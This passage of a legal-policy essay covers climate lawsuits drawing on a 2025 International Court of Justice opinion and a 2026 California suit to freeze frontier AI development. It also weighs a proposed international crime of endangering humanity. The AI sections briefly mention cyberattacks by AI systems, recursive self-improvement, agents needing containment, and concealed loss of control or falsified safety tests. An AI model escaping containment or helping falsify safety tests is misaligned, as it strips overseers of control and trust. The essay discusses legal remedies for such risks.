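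Some of the complainants lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. The court heard their claims because it could not rule out that the German constitution obliges the state to protect people abroad from climate change, but it did not decide whether such a duty exists. It reasoned that any such duty would differ in content from the duty at home, because Germany has no power to build flood defences or relocate people in another country. Germany had joined the Paris Agreement and adopted climate targets, so the court found no breach. The argument about freedom also failed for the foreign complainants, because future German restrictions would not apply to them.

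This reasoning is convincing on flood defences but less so on German emissions, which Germany controls completely. A complainant in Bangladesh needs German officials to restrict German power stations, not to act in Bangladesh. The court's willingness to hear the claims is therefore more useful to future claimants than its reasons for rejecting them.

### How national courts have used the 2025 opinion

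Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026) describes three decisions that relied on the opinion in its first year.

In September 2025, Canada's Federal Court struck out a claim by Wet'suwet'en chiefs as too broad but let them amend it. The judge said the opinion does not bind Canadian courts but can influence how they interpret domestic law.

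In January 2026, a court in The Hague ruled for Greenpeace and residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. It found that the Netherlands was not contributing fairly to limiting warming and had discriminated against the islanders in planning protective measures. It ordered the government to write new rules within 18 months but did not set a target itself. Legal scholars writing in Verfassungsblog object that the court treated decisions of climate conferences as binding without a clear legal basis, although the International Court of Justice accepts this only in limited cases. That weakness could matter on appeal.

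The third case reached furthest across borders. In June 2026 a Paris court gave the oil company TotalEnergies six months to include in its risk plan the emissions from burning the fuel that it and its subsidiaries sell. The court relied on a 2017 French law that requires large companies to guard against serious harm from their operations, and used the opinion to decide that such harm includes climate change. The ruling covers fuel burned anywhere in the world. It requires the company to plan for the risk but does not limit its emissions.

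The judges in all three cases used the opinion to interpret law they already had to apply, so claimants in countries without suitable laws will gain less from it. ThePrint reported that nearly two-thirds of climate lawsuits are in the United States, where courts have been ambivalent about the International Court's opinions.

### The California suit to block frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four American non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, and their complaint targets practices such as recursive self-improvement, in which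 AI systems help to build more capable ones (*Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). The companies had not responded when the suit was first reported, and no court had ruled.

The suit avoids most of the obstacles to an international claim. The plaintiffs do not need to attribute anything to the United States, establish jurisdiction over people abroad or get anyone's consent. The law lets a judge order a company to stop an unlawful practice before it causes a disaster. An order against these five companies would also protect people in every country, although none of the plaintiffs represents them.

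But the case will be hard to win. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let an association count staff time it had spent countering a practice as such a loss, which may help these groups. Plaintiffs must also show that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair, and no statute forbids building a more capable model. California's SB 53 regulates frontier developers without stopping them, which suggests legislators meant the work to continue under supervision. A judge may well decide that whether to halt an entire industry is a question for the legislature.

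A narrower order would be easier to get, such as one requiring a company to keep agents off the open internet until it can contain them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is better suited to getting such an order, because it concerns specific incidents and the state has clearer authority to bring it.

### A crime of endangering humanity

Every remedy so far targets a state or a company. In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed that international law should also punish individuals for "postericide", which she defines as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. The International Criminal Court would try these cases under her proposal. Prosecutors could act before a catastrophe, because the crime lies in creating the danger.

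The idea has a sound basis in ordinary criminal law, which punishes drunk drivers even if they hit nobody. It would also reach people whom other remedies miss. A minister who hides an outbreak does not personally pay any compensation the state may owe, and a company director can resign before a lawsuit ends.

However, people must be able to know in advance what criminal law forbids. Experts disagree about whether training a particular AI model could lead to extinction, so a developer could not know whether training it was a crime. The offence also fits climate change badly, because no single person's conduct is enough to cause extinction. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so executives who study the danger and warn the public would be easier to convict than those who avoid the subject. The California complaint already uses such warnings as evidence.

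The International Criminal Court also lacks authority where it would matter most, because the United States, China, Russia and India have not joined it. It can try their nationals for crimes committed in a member state, but it could not try an American developer who endangers humanity without yet harming anyone and has acted only in California. Members would have to amend the court's statute to add the new crime, and the court could not try that crime if it was committed by the nationals, or on the territory, of a member that rejected the amendment. In 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding a crime of severe environmental destruction, and even that better-known idea has moved slowly.

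National legislators could achieve much of McKinnon's aim with narrower offences. They could make it a crime to conceal a laboratory escape or a loss of control over an AI system, to falsify a safety test, or to defy an official order to halt. Prosecutors could prove any of these without having to show that humanity had nearly died out.
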